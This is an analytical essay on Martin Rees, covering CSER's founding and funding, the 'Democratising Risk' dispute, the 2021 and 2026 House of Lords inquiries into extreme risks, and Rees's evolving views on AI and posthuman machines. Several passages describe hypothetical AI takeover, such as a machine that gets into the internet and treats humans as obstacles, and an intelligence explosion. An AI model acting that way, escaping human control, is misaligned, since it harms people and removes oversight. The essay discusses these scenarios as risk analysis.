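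CSER's claims to have influenced policy are harder to judge. It says, for example, that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. But the encyclical came out in June 2015, three months before the centre's first postdoctoral researchers arrived. Any influence the workshops had probably came from CSER's senior founders and advisers, who would have had access to the Vatican without the centre.

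### Rees's share

The three founders had somewhat different priorities for the centre. Tallinn told Popular Science that CSER's work on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons was a set of "gateway drugs" that might eventually lead people to worry about superintelligence. When another guest at a Cambridge dinner tried to talk about the news, Tallinn replied, "I am not interested in near-term risks." Rees was most worried about biological risks.

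Hebden attributes the range of subjects CSER took on, including synthetic biology and geoengineering, to Rees's influence. This is probably Rees's most distinctive contribution. The 2012 text already mentioned biotechnology and climate change, so his influence seems to have begun before the launch. Without him, Price and Tallinn might well have founded a centre for AI safety, and Tallinn was already funding several AI safety groups. Bostrom's institute had been studying existential risk at Oxford since 2005, so academic work on the subject did not depend on Cambridge.

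Rees brought his 2003 book, his contacts and a well-known name to the centre. He gave speeches and interviews, and joined Price and Tallinn for its first public lecture, in February 2014. He later directed a CSER research project, "A Science of Global Risk", for the Templeton World Charity Foundation. He may also have helped CSER raise money, though no public record shows it. Trinity College, where Rees was Master until 2012, set up the Isaac Newton Trust, whose grant rescued CSER's finances in 2018 or soon after. This link is suggestive but does not prove that he was involved in the grant.

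Rees's colleagues did most of the work of setting up the centre. A staff profile published by CRASSH, the humanities centre that first housed CSER, credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with taking it "from concept to physical centre", securing its funding and recruiting its researchers. People tend to write their own staff profiles, but Hebden's account and the 2013 post agree with this one. The staff and their collaborators elsewhere, rather than the founders, also produced most of the research.

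### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Kemp, who worked at CSER, published *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of existential risk studies. It argued that the field needed better methods, a wider range of people and more democratic policy recommendations (Cremer and Kemp, 2021).

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, measured by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards. (Longtermists hold that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now.) By this definition, humans could live contentedly as farmers for a million years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because they never fulfilled their technological potential. In a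 revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that most people do not share these values, and that researchers who speak for all of humanity should not build them into the definition of existential catastrophe. They wanted researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from what would make it bad.

A commenter called Rubi, who gave the most detailed reply on the effective altruists' online forum, thought the paper poorly argued because it covered too much and often skipped the other side's answers. For example, Cremer and Kemp doubted that speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would work better than banning the dangerous ones, but did not discuss the arguments that it would. They also said little about how a democracy could represent people not yet born. On the idea of a future without industry, Rubi pointed out that nearly half of all children had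 died in societies without it. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to expose open questions rather than settle them, and that nobody demanded so many counterarguments from papers with orthodox conclusions.

Rubi's point about child deaths is a strong reply to anyone attracted to the farming society. But it is a moral argument, and Cremer and Kemp complained that such arguments were hidden in a definition. Their complaint applies less to Rees than to Bostrom, since people can fear the collapse of civilisation without being transhumanists.

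Cremer also wrote, in a post published with the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. She did not know whether the fear was justified, but she thought that letting "a handful of wealthy donors and their advisors" decide how a field develops was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". She called for more varied funding and protection for whistle-blowers.

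Several people who controlled funding replied within days. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what Cremer had gone through and offered to fund critical work. A grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions, and someone from Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for the organisation. These promises were welcome but did not remove the problem, because researchers may censor themselves even if no donor would punish them. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, and many groups lost money they had been counting on, which supported Cremer's advice about varied funding.

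CSER seems less open to this charge than the field as a whole, but not free of it. Its list of donors for 2019 to 2024 included a Cambridge trust, an environmental foundation and an investment company, but not Open Philanthropy. But it also included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Kemp kept his job, and two of his colleagues at CSER reprinted the paper in an anthology they edited in 2024.

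### CSER in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme centre and a third centre that works on AI. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute had funded a five-year post, but he left after about 18 months to run Columbia's AI initiatives. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor an initial one-year term and listed securing "longevity for the Centre within the University" among the duties.

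In March 2025 the post of director passed to S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who studies nuclear war and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks (Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*). She was still director in 2026. That May, CSER published a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she warned that leaders with only about 15 minutes to decide on a nuclear response might rely on AI systems, some of which tend to escalate quickly.

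In 2024 Avin took charge of a new programme of AI safety grants, and CSER promoted research on regulating AI through the computing power it needs (CSER's *Haydn Belfield talks about the Hollywoodification of Nuclear Weapons*). Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs a separate Cambridge programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which started as a collaboration between CSER and the Leverhulme centre.

CSER has also begun teaching a one-year master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, which covers AI, nuclear risks, pandemics and disasters (University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate*). When CSER advertised for a director in 2024, it said the case for making the post permanent depended on the success of this course. If enough students enrol, their fees could give the centre a steadier income than the donations and short grants it has always relied on.

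## The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks

CSER was also the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge students founded in 2017. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers from different parties. They can hold meetings and publish papers, but ministers are not obliged to respond to them. This one tried to get politicians to consider people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Rees was one of the peers who supported it.

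In 2020 Rees proposed a special inquiry committee. The House of Lords sets up a few of these each year, each to study a single subject for about a year and publish a report. By convention, the government replies to the report in writing.

### The committee and its witnesses

When the Lords debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023, its chair, the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot, said the chaotic first reaction to Covid-19, in Britain and elsewhere, had shown a lack of preparation that amounted to complacency (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*). This led Rees to approach "the powers that be" and suggest a committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks of every kind. Rees had made much the same case since 2003, but in 2020 few people in Parliament still needed persuading that an unlikely disaster could happen.

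The Lords appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, with Rees among its 12 members. The others included two former defence secretaries, Lord Browne and Lord Robertson, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired an earlier Lords inquiry into AI. Over seven months the committee questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. It also received 99 written submissions. Simon Beard of CSER gave evidence, as did Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme centre, two researchers from Bostrom's institute, and David Spiegelhalter, one of CSER's first advisers. Rees's circle was therefore well represented, but officials, engineers, insurers and emergency planners far outnumbered these five.

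The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. It concluded that Britain's system for managing risk, which other countries had admired before the pandemic, was deficient and too inflexible.

### How the government scored risks

Every two years the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of the dangers facing Britain. The 2019 edition covered about 130 of them. The National Risk Register is the public version of the assessment.

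For each danger, the responsible government department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which lies between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The scenario then received a score from one to five for how likely it was to happen within the next two years, and another for how much damage it would do. Each extra point meant ten times the likelihood or ten times the damage.

On scales like these, adding the two scores ranks risks by expected harm. A scenario with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 is 10,000 times less likely than one with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1, but it is also 10,000 times as damaging, so the two do the same harm on average. Adding the scores therefore doesn't underweight rare disasters, but the committee still found a bias against them. One reason may be that officials chose which risks to list by their likelihood over two years, so a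 rare disaster could be left out before anyone assessed its impact. The impact scale also stops at five, so a disaster far worse than the threshold for the top score gets no extra weight.

The method also depends on the choice of scenarios. The government had ranked a pandemic among the gravest threats to the country for a decade, but it expected influenza. Its advice was that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Arbuthnot put the toll by the time of the 2023 debate at 211,000, about 2,100 times the estimate. Counting deaths alone, the estimate was off by more than three points on a scale with only four steps from bottom to top.

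Roger Hargreaves, the secretariat's director, had told the committee that foreign governments regarded the assessment as a gold standard. The members replied that it was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. They wanted officials to write several scenarios for each risk and to plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as full hospitals or a loss of power. This is sound advice, because preparing for full hospitals helps whichever virus causes a pandemic.

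### Why two years is too short

Small yearly risks add up, as in the arithmetic behind Rees's even odds. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years and an 18 per cent chance within twenty. A minister who expects to change jobs within two years can reasonably hope that someone else will have to deal with it, but the country faces the risk for the whole twenty years.

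A longer horizon makes every constant risk look bigger without changing their order, but it can change the order when some risks are growing. The last row of this table shows an invented risk that starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every four years.

| Yearly risk | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 14% | 18% |
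| Constant 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1%, doubling every four years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 15% |

Over two years, the growing risk looks the same as the small constant one and about a tenth as serious as the large one, a difference of one full point on the government's scale. Over twenty years, it is almost as serious as the large one. In the same debate as Arbuthnot, Rees (2023) argued that engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks are surely growing in this way, and that the country should plan "maybe 20 years ahead".

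The committee wanted risks assessed over five years as standard, and also over 15 years if they were slow-building, unpredictable, unlikely or especially serious. The government agreed to look up to five years ahead where appropriate, but said that estimates for malicious risks became unacceptably uncertain after two. The 2023 public register followed that division, so it still used the two-year period for cyberattacks and terrorism, including the bioterror that Rees feared most.

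The government's reason has some merit, since even the best forecasters have a good record only a year or two ahead, and nobody could give a reliable figure for a biological attack in 15 years' time. But that uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range rather than omit the later years. It takes years to build a vaccine factory or train specialists, so anyone deciding now whether to do so is already relying on a guess about how dangerous the 2030s will be.

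### Secrecy, money and cascading failures

Officials wrote and checked the risk assessment largely in private. They consulted nine groups of experts, but details of the groups, including their members, were not readily available. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that reviews natural hazards, told the committee that some of those bodies lacked the security clearance to read everything they were supposed to review. Hargreaves said that finding people to challenge the assessment independently was probably his highest priority for the next round.

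In June 2021 the members got permission to read the less secret of the assessment's two versions. They judged that much of it should be public. Their judgment carries more weight because they had read the document, although the public could not check it. Secrecy is much harder to defend for floods and volcanoes than for terrorism, where attackers could exploit a list of weak points.

Nobody outside a department checked its plans properly either. Each department prepared for its own risks, and the secretariat had no power to audit those preparations. A cabinet subcommittee had overseen the work, but the government suspended the subcommittee in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic.

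The committee also blamed the Treasury. The government's rules for judging spending reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for every year of delay, which members thought discouraged prevention. At the standard rate of 3.5 per cent, £1 billion of damage avoided in 20 years' time counts as about £500 million today. But this does not explain why governments spend so little on prevention. The committee cited research suggesting that preparing for disasters saves about four times what it costs on average. If a scheme cost £100 million and saved £400 million in 20 years' time, the savings would count as about £200 million today, still twice the cost.

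Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, gave the committee a more convincing explanation. He said no minister for resilience would ever be senior enough to make the chancellor and prime minister pay for something that was not happening instead of something that was. Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman added that any one major disaster is unlikely during a single government's term, and that voters may see it as a waste to prepare for a disaster that never comes.

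A severe solar storm is the committee's best example of a cascading failure, in which a breakdown in one network brings down others that depend on it. The storm could damage transformers in the electricity grid, and repairs could take weeks or months. Arbuthnot told the Lords that water would stop because electric pumps move it, and mobile phones would fail because their masts need power. The country would have perhaps 12 hours' warning. Assessing each risk separately can easily underestimate such an event, because the largest losses come from the links between networks.

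The last storm of this size, the Carrington Event, was in 1859. Arbuthnot complained that officials had changed their estimate from one such storm in 100 years to one in 200 because none had come for more than a century, which he called an odd approach to probability. The change was more reasonable than he allowed, because the quiet period is mild evidence for the lower figure. The chance of 150 quiet years is 47 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, but only 22 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Even at the lower figure, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance of a storm within 20 years. Arbuthnot argued more convincingly that the right question about such an event is whether we would want to be able to survive it.

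### AI and biotechnology

AI was one of the committee's case studies, and several witnesses, including Beard and Cave, said that countries should work together on its dangers. But the committee made no recommendation specifically about AI. It wrote more generally that new technology had increased the threat from people who misuse it, and that dependence on electricity and the internet had made the country vulnerable to cascading failures.

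The government was setting up a unit to study emerging technologies but had no plans to use its findings in the national risk assessment, which was more worrying than the members made it sound. The assessment also covered only the next two years, so it was badly suited to a technology that was improving fast. In its reply, the government promised to study how long-term trends, including digital technology, might change existing risks or create new ones.

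The report covers biology more fully, with a separate box on "bioterror and bio-error". Rees's term "bio-error" is the clearest trace of him in a document that 12 people produced. The report's examples are the anthrax letters of 2001 and a smallpox outbreak near the Aral Sea in 1971, which it attributes to a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory. The committee noted that researchers could now recreate known viruses and make bacteria more dangerous, and that there was little global oversight of such work. It wrote only that there was no evidence of malicious intent behind Covid-19, which left open the possibility of an accident.

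In his 2023 speech Rees listed what he called "newly emergent mega-threats": fragile supply chains, natural and engineered viruses, cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war. He did not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT six weeks earlier. He warned Parliament about AI in other debates.

### What the government did

The committee made 30 recommendations. The government answered each one in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 17 March 2022. It accepted nine, agreed "with the principle" of 18, put off a decision on one and rejected two. Agreement in principle committed ministers to very little, so the later record is a better guide to the inquiry's effect. The table covers the main proposals, including one on local resilience forums, the partnerships in which councils, emergency services and hospitals plan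 together.

| Recommendation in 2021 | Reply in March 2022 | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back a cabinet subcommittee on threats and hazards | Accepted | Adopted: ministers had already set one up |
| Write a new biological security strategy | Accepted | Adopted: published in June 2023 |
| Train more people in emergency planning | Accepted | Adopted: a UK Resilience Academy now exists |
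| Assess risks over five years, and the rarest and gravest over 15 | Agreed in principle | Diluted: up to five years for most risks, but two for attacks |
| Publish most of the secret risk assessment | Agreed in principle | Diluted: a fuller public register in 2023, but still too little openness, according to a second Lords committee |
| Publish a brochure on preparedness every two years | Agreed in principle | Diluted: a public information campaign, launched in October 2026 |
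| Set a spending target and keep a register of ageing infrastructure | Agreed in principle with investing in resilience | Diluted: the reply promised neither |
| Give local resilience forums a firm basis in law | Agreed in principle | Not done: the second committee asked again |
| Create an independent office to audit preparedness | Agreed in principle, decision postponed | Refused in January 2023 |
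| Make infrastructure operators publish audited emergency plans | Rejected | Refused |
| Pay volunteers for the working days they miss | Rejected | Refused |

Ministers rejected the duty on infrastructure operators, saying that departments already worked closely with these companies and that published plans might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The risk of revealing weaknesses is a good argument against publishing the plans in full, but it does not explain why nobody should have to audit them.

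The independent office was the committee's central proposal. Under a new government chief risk officer, it would have set standards, audited departments and reported on how ready the country was. In 2022 the government said it would consider the idea, but warned that a new body might make the people who manage the risks less accountable. That December it published a resilience framework without the office. A month later, the minister replying to the House of Lords debate confirmed that the government had chosen not to create a new body and said it was addressing the "spirit" of the proposal (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

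Rees welcomed the framework. He told the Lords that it proposed a head of resilience equal in rank to the National Security Adviser, an annual statement to Parliament, a training academy and a national programme of emergency exercises. But he also wanted a full-time cabinet minister for resilience and an independent institute, set up by law, to tell Parliament whether ministers' claims were true. His models were the Climate Change Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which check the government's climate policy and its public finances. Arbuthnot called the framework a good start but thought it made too little provision for independent challenge. He also found something ominous in its promise that the Treasury would "continue" to seek value for money, because he wanted the Treasury to change its approach.

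Rees and Arbuthnot had the stronger argument. The two existing watchdogs publish their findings and leave the decisions to ministers, who remain accountable for them. But a watchdog may not achieve much. The Climate Change Committee reported in 2021 that Britain had the resources to adapt to a changing climate but had failed to keep up with the risk. An independent office for resilience could likewise have published accurate warnings, only for the Treasury to decline to fund the response.

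The official inquiry into Covid-19 recommended an independent statutory body in its first report, in July 2024. In a House of Lords debate in July 2026, a peer was still asking for one to assess the government's work, which the government currently assesses itself. That same month, the government published a progress report on its latest plan, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

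It is hard to say how many of the changes the committee caused. The government had begun work on a resilience strategy before the committee reported, and said in its reply that officials had already identified many of the same improvements. Rees and his colleagues probably had most influence on the risk assessment, because the government was reviewing the assessment's method at the time and discussed the review with them. The subcommittee, the academy and the biological strategy might well have come anyway after such a deadly pandemic.

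### The second committee, in 2026

On 27 January 2026 the Lords appointed another special committee on nearly the same subject, the National Resilience Committee, chaired by Baroness Coussins. The committee had until 30 November to report, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which submitted evidence. It published its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), on 16 November. Neither Rees nor anyone else from the 2021 committee was a member.

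The new members repeated most of the earlier findings. They wrote that Britain was underprepared and that the government appeared complacent. They found that it was still the case that plans dealt with one emergency at a time and neglected crises that set off others, that departments worked separately, and that ministers were too "squeamish" to tell the public about the threats. Like their predecessors, they argued that prevention is cheaper than recovery and that supply chains should run "just in case" rather than "just in time".

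Several of the 2026 proposals are also familiar. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee asked for a legal basis for local resilience forums, legal duties for businesses essential to national resilience, and a preparedness booklet for every household. Sweden already had such a booklet when the first committee reported. The UK government's public campaign, "Be Ready", had begun only weeks before the new report. In *Action stations*, written for the Institute for Government, Driscoll (2026) pointed out that the campaign came four and a half years after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert.

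The second committee was much more concerned with hostile states than the first had been. It warned of cyberattacks, proxy violence and threats to undersea cables from Russia, China and Iran. It was shocked to find that Britain imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics and has made no antibiotics since its last factory closed in 2025. It also quoted the head of MI5 as saying that AI was "supercharging" dangers from cyberattacks to biological weapons. In 2021 Rees and his colleagues had treated AI and biological weapons mostly as separate subjects. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that the new committee also thought a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament was too weak, although it had been in development for more than five years.

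The two committees disagreed about who should be in charge. The first had doubted that a minister could solve the problem, for the reason Letwin gave, and favoured an independent office. The second mainly proposed a dedicated cabinet minister, supported by a chief resilience officer of the highest civil service rank, and did not include an independent watchdog among its key recommendations. Rees had asked for both in 2023, which is more sensible, because a minister can argue for money and a watchdog can report whether the spending has worked. The request for a chief resilience officer suggests that the head of resilience whom Rees had welcomed never gained the standing he expected.

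The 2021 report gains some support from the fact that 12 different people reached such similar conclusions, though less than it may seem. A committee that Parliament sets up to study preparedness is unlikely to conclude that all is well, and some of the evidence came from people who had also given evidence to the first committee. One was Hargreaves, the official beside the security minister when members questioned her in July (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

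The second committee counted dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, and found that most had no connection with the others. The Covid-19 inquiry had already called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity", a phrase Coussins quoted while her committee was at work. Since 2021 the government has been more willing to create new bodies and documents than to give anyone the power to check whether they work. By convention it has two months to answer the new report, until the middle of January 2027.

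## How AI entered his books and essays

Rees left AI out of the "mega-threats" he listed for the Lords in 2023, but he had been writing about superintelligence for 20 years. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. He treated it as a minor, speculative topic in his 2003 book. In *On the Future* (2018), he gave AI slightly more pages than biotechnology, but most of them covered jobs, games and driverless cars rather than machines that escape human control.

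### Superhuman machines in 2003

In the prologue to *Our Final Hour*, Rees listed new threats, starting with engineered viruses and ending with runaway nanomachines and then superintelligent computers. He wrote that we "may even one day" face the last two. None of the book's 12 chapters has AI as its main subject. Superintelligence comes up in "Technology Shock", a 16-page chapter that also covers changes to human beings. Rees gave 32 pages to terror, error and the people who might cause them.

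That chapter opens with the warning that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". The idea comes from I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Scientific American's review *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one than humans can, and that one could design something better still. Good thought this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

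Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people *need* ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Rees's version omits "need" and the condition, so it could describe either a machine that does all our inventing for us or one that wipes us out.

Good's argument shows that machines might improve themselves, but not how fast. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later machine does the same. If every design is equally difficult, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an unlimited number of them fit into four years. If each design is twice as difficult as the last, every step takes two years, so progress is rapid but steady. If each is three times as difficult, the steps take two years, three years, four and a half years and so on, and there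 is no explosion. Rees has repeated Good's idea several times without discussing which of these cases is likely.

Readers in 2003 took little notice of it. Turney mentioned super-intelligent robots in his review, along with genetically modified organisms and nanomachines, but reported that biology alarmed Rees most because its dangers were closer to reality. In the interview with Vision, Rees discussed mind-altering drugs, genetic changes and brain implants, but not superintelligent machines.

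### Lectures and essays, 2010 to 2015

Rees gave four Reith Lectures for the BBC in 2010 and published them as *From Here to Infinity* the next year. None had AI as its main subject, but he reused extracts from them in *On the Future*, where he acknowledged that he had developed his themes partly through giving the lectures.

He said much more about AI in a 2014 lecture at Harvard, *The world in 2050 and beyond*. He placed it among developments after 2050 and warned that scientists have a "rotten record" as forecasters. He recalled that an earlier Astronomer Royal had called space travel "utter bilge" in the 1950s.

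The lecture describes most of the AI dangers he later wrote about. A "hyper computer" might let whoever controlled it dominate international finance and strategy. Robots might replace white-collar workers, even lawyers, for which he cited *The Second Machine Age*. A machine might also develop a mind of its own, get into the internet and everything connected to it, and treat humans as an encumbrance. This last danger is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes.

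Rees did not say how likely an AI takeover was. He reported that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis wanted guidelines for responsible innovation, that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought worries about a takeover were misguided, and that the philosopher John Searle denied that a machine could have a mind. Rees was more confident that autonomous robots would transform society before 2100, though he thought they might still be only "idiot savants". He still described a fanatic with a virus as his "worst nightmare".

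He then said that the scenarios he had described, including the unintended consequences of advanced technology, would not wipe everybody out. He turned to atomic bombs and particle accelerators for truly existential risks. This division is odd, because a machine that controlled the world's networks and treated people as obstacles would be a more plausible cause of extinction than an accelerator, whose safety Rees himself had helped to demonstrate.

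Early in 2015 Rees contributed *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* to the website Edge, which had asked its writers what they thought about machines that think. He argued that experts disagreed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". Cautious people expected machines to surpass human abilities over centuries and others expected it within decades, but either was an instant compared with the billions of years ahead. That is a reasonable view for a cosmologist, but for a government the rate matters most, because it determines whether there is time to wait for better evidence, as there would be with 200 years to prepare but not with 20.

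In May 2015 the Telegraph published his essay under the headline *How soon will robots take over the world?*, with an introduction about an AI "explosion". Rees opened with a joke about an Indian tycoon who had mistaken him for an astrologer, and remarked that scientists are often worse forecasters than science fiction writers.

By December he was writing more about the near future. In a lecture published as *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), he asked who would be liable for a driverless car's accidents, and cited the economics commentator Martin Wolf on the need to redistribute the wealth robots would create. He also discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, calling it "scary and scholarly".

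### *On the Future*

Biotechnology takes up about 22 pages of *On the Future* and AI about 25. Rees starts his discussion of AI by explaining machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples instead of detailed instructions. To recognise a face, the computer uses successive layers of processing, which pick out lines and edges and pass the results on to further layers. Rees credits the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as a pioneer of the basic ideas, which date from the 1980s. They became useful about two decades later because computer speeds doubled every two years, making computers about 1,000 times faster over that period.

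His main example is Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but expert players had helped program it. AlphaGo, from Hassabis's company DeepMind, beat a champion at Go in 2016 after studying huge numbers of games and playing against itself. A year later AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and became world-class within a day. Rees stresses that the designers do not know how such a program chooses its moves.

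Opaque decisions are therefore the first danger he describes at length. A person who is sent to prison, advised to have surgery or given a poor credit rating expects to hear the reasons and be able to contest them. Rees thinks people would be entitled to feel uneasy about leaving such decisions to an algorithm, even if it did better than humans on average. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *On the Future by Rees*, on Overcoming Bias, that we already live with many opaque algorithms, including those behind credit ratings. That is true, but American lenders must by law give reasons when they refuse credit, so legislators have already accepted part of what Rees asks for.

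He gives jobs the most space, about 12 pages. He expects machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail, as well as routine legal work, accountancy, coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. He thinks plumbers and gardeners will be among the hardest to replace. He would rather spend the proceeds of automation on more and better-paid carers than on a universal income. He points out that rich people, who can choose any kind of help they like, choose human beings.

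Rees's argument that job losses could lead to social breakdown depends on trade. Countries in East Asia grew rich partly by making goods more cheaply than Western workers could. If robots make it profitable to bring factories back to rich countries, poor countries in Africa and the Middle East lose that opportunity. Their people can see on their phones what they are missing, and Rees expects bitterness, migration and conflict, with autonomous weapons making the conflicts worse. Hanson answered that there is little evidence that awareness of inequality causes violence. This is a serious objection to the last step, although a lack of jobs could make a country unstable whatever its people knew about life elsewhere. Rees also worries about attacks on car software and failures in the networks that supply cities, which he thinks would become uninhabitable within days without electricity.

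He gives loss of control much less space. He writes that an AI must have a goal, and that the hard part is giving it the common sense to stop pursuing that goal when this would require violating ethical norms. Later, in a section headed "Truly existential risks?", he spends several pages on accelerators and one sentence on the advice that AI developers should avoid scenarios in which a machine "takes over". He adds that dangers of this kind should not be ignored "even if deemed highly improbable", but does not quite give his own estimate of their probability. Unlike in 2014, he does place AI takeover under existential risks, where it belongs.

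Rees kept the same balance in his next works. In *Visions of the technological future*, a 2020 essay for the New Statesman, he wrote that AI and biotechnology might help solve the world's crises or "radically destabilise societies". His first example was genome sequencing. He opened *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022) with three challenges, two of which were AI and biotechnology.

### What has happened since

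Rees hedged most of his forecasts, and several of his cautious remarks have dated faster than his bold ones.

| What Rees wrote | When | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can't tie your shoelaces | 2014 and 2015 | Google DeepMind showed robot arms tying them in 2024 |
| It is unclear whether automated cars will ever be safe on ordinary streets | 2018 | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and later in larger cities |
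| Machines can replace many coders | 2018 | AI writes much of the code at the companies that develop it |
| Translation between languages will soon be routine | 2018 | Correct |
| Faked video may become too convincing for people to trust what they see | 2018 | Correct |
| The public will not accept airliners without pilots | 2018 | Still untested, since no airline flies them |

His most important mistake was about how machines would learn to deal with people. A program can play millions of games of Go in a short time, but Rees thought it would have to watch real people in their homes to learn about human behaviour, and that the slowness of life would leave it bewildered. He quoted Russell's example of a machine that tries scrambling eggs and poking electric sockets without ever getting clear feedback. Language models avoided most of this difficulty by learning to discuss motives, jokes and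 ethics from what people had already written. The difficulty has lasted longer for household robots, which Russell's example fits best.

In 2018 Rees also told Undark that AI might do string theory calculations far beyond human powers, and so test whether a version of the theory is correct. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, but it has not settled string theory. His range of "decades" or "centuries" for human-level AI could still prove right, but "centuries" now looks very hard to defend.

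### Machines as explorers of space

Rees also claims that, in the long run, machines rather than biological humans will explore space beyond the solar system. His argument begins with cost. In *On the Future*, he admits that a robotic rover on Mars may miss things a human geologist would notice, but he argues that robots are improving quickly and that sending people remains far more expensive. He would leave human spaceflight to privately funded thrill-seekers, and he rejects mass emigration as a "dangerous delusion" because nowhere else in the solar system is as pleasant as even the top of Everest.

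The few people who do settle on Mars play a large part in Rees's account of the future. They will be badly adapted to Mars and beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they will have both the motive and the freedom to redesign themselves. In *Curtains For Us All?* (2017), he suggested that they might use genetic modification, merge with machines, or even download themselves into computers. Once their descendants are electronic, they will need no atmosphere and may prefer zero gravity.

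This is more plausible than it sounds, given the travel times. Rees mentions a scheme to use a laser to push very light probes to a fifth of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe would reach the nearest star in about 21 years and cross the galaxy in about half a million years, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the time the sun has left. No human crew could make the longer journey, but a machine that could repair itself might.

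He applies the same reasoning to aliens. If a species has technology for 10,000 years before machines replace it, and the machines last a billion years, someone who picks up its signals at a random time has only about one chance in 100,000 of finding the biological stage. Any aliens we detect will therefore probably be electronic. This assumes that machine civilisations last that long and keep sending detectable signals, and nobody knows whether either is true.

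Hanson mainly objected to the idea that the change would happen fastest away from Earth. People and businesses gain from being near one another, so he expected most activity to stay on Earth until the planet filled up. He also argued that changes that gave an advantage in space would give one on Earth. He suspected Rees of trying to reassure readers that posthumans need not bother them if they stayed at home. The record so far supports Hanson, since AI has advanced a great deal in data centres on Earth while nobody has set foot on Mars.

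### Fearing AI and welcoming its successors

Rees calls the prospect that machines will surpass us a "cause for optimism", because the civilisation that replaces ours might achieve things we cannot understand. In *Reasons to be cheerless*, a review of the book, Ahuja (2018) found him strangely untroubled by this and concluded that he sees humanity as a stage in evolution and has no special affection for it. That seems too harsh, because Rees spends most of the book on how to keep people fed, employed and safe.

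Rees can consistently fear one kind of AI and hope for another. He fears that people will lose their jobs, their security or their lives in the next few decades. His hopes are for machines that are our descendants in a loose sense and take over after a long time, mostly away from Earth. These hopes depend on the machines being conscious. If they are "zombies", with no inner life, he thinks the posthuman future would be bleak.

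Whether Rees's hopes and fears fit together depends on those qualifications, which he has changed over time. He reuses paragraphs, so small changes in wording are informative. For example, a tribute to the builders of Ely Cathedral in the Harvard lecture reappears in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2021) as a tribute to the builders of Notre Dame. In the lecture of December 2015, he thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth", because chemistry limits living brains more than electronic ones. In *On the Future* he kept the reasoning and most of the sentence but dropped "on Earth". He added that he would not want humanity to change so rapidly on Earth, where our survival depends on keeping AI "benevolent".

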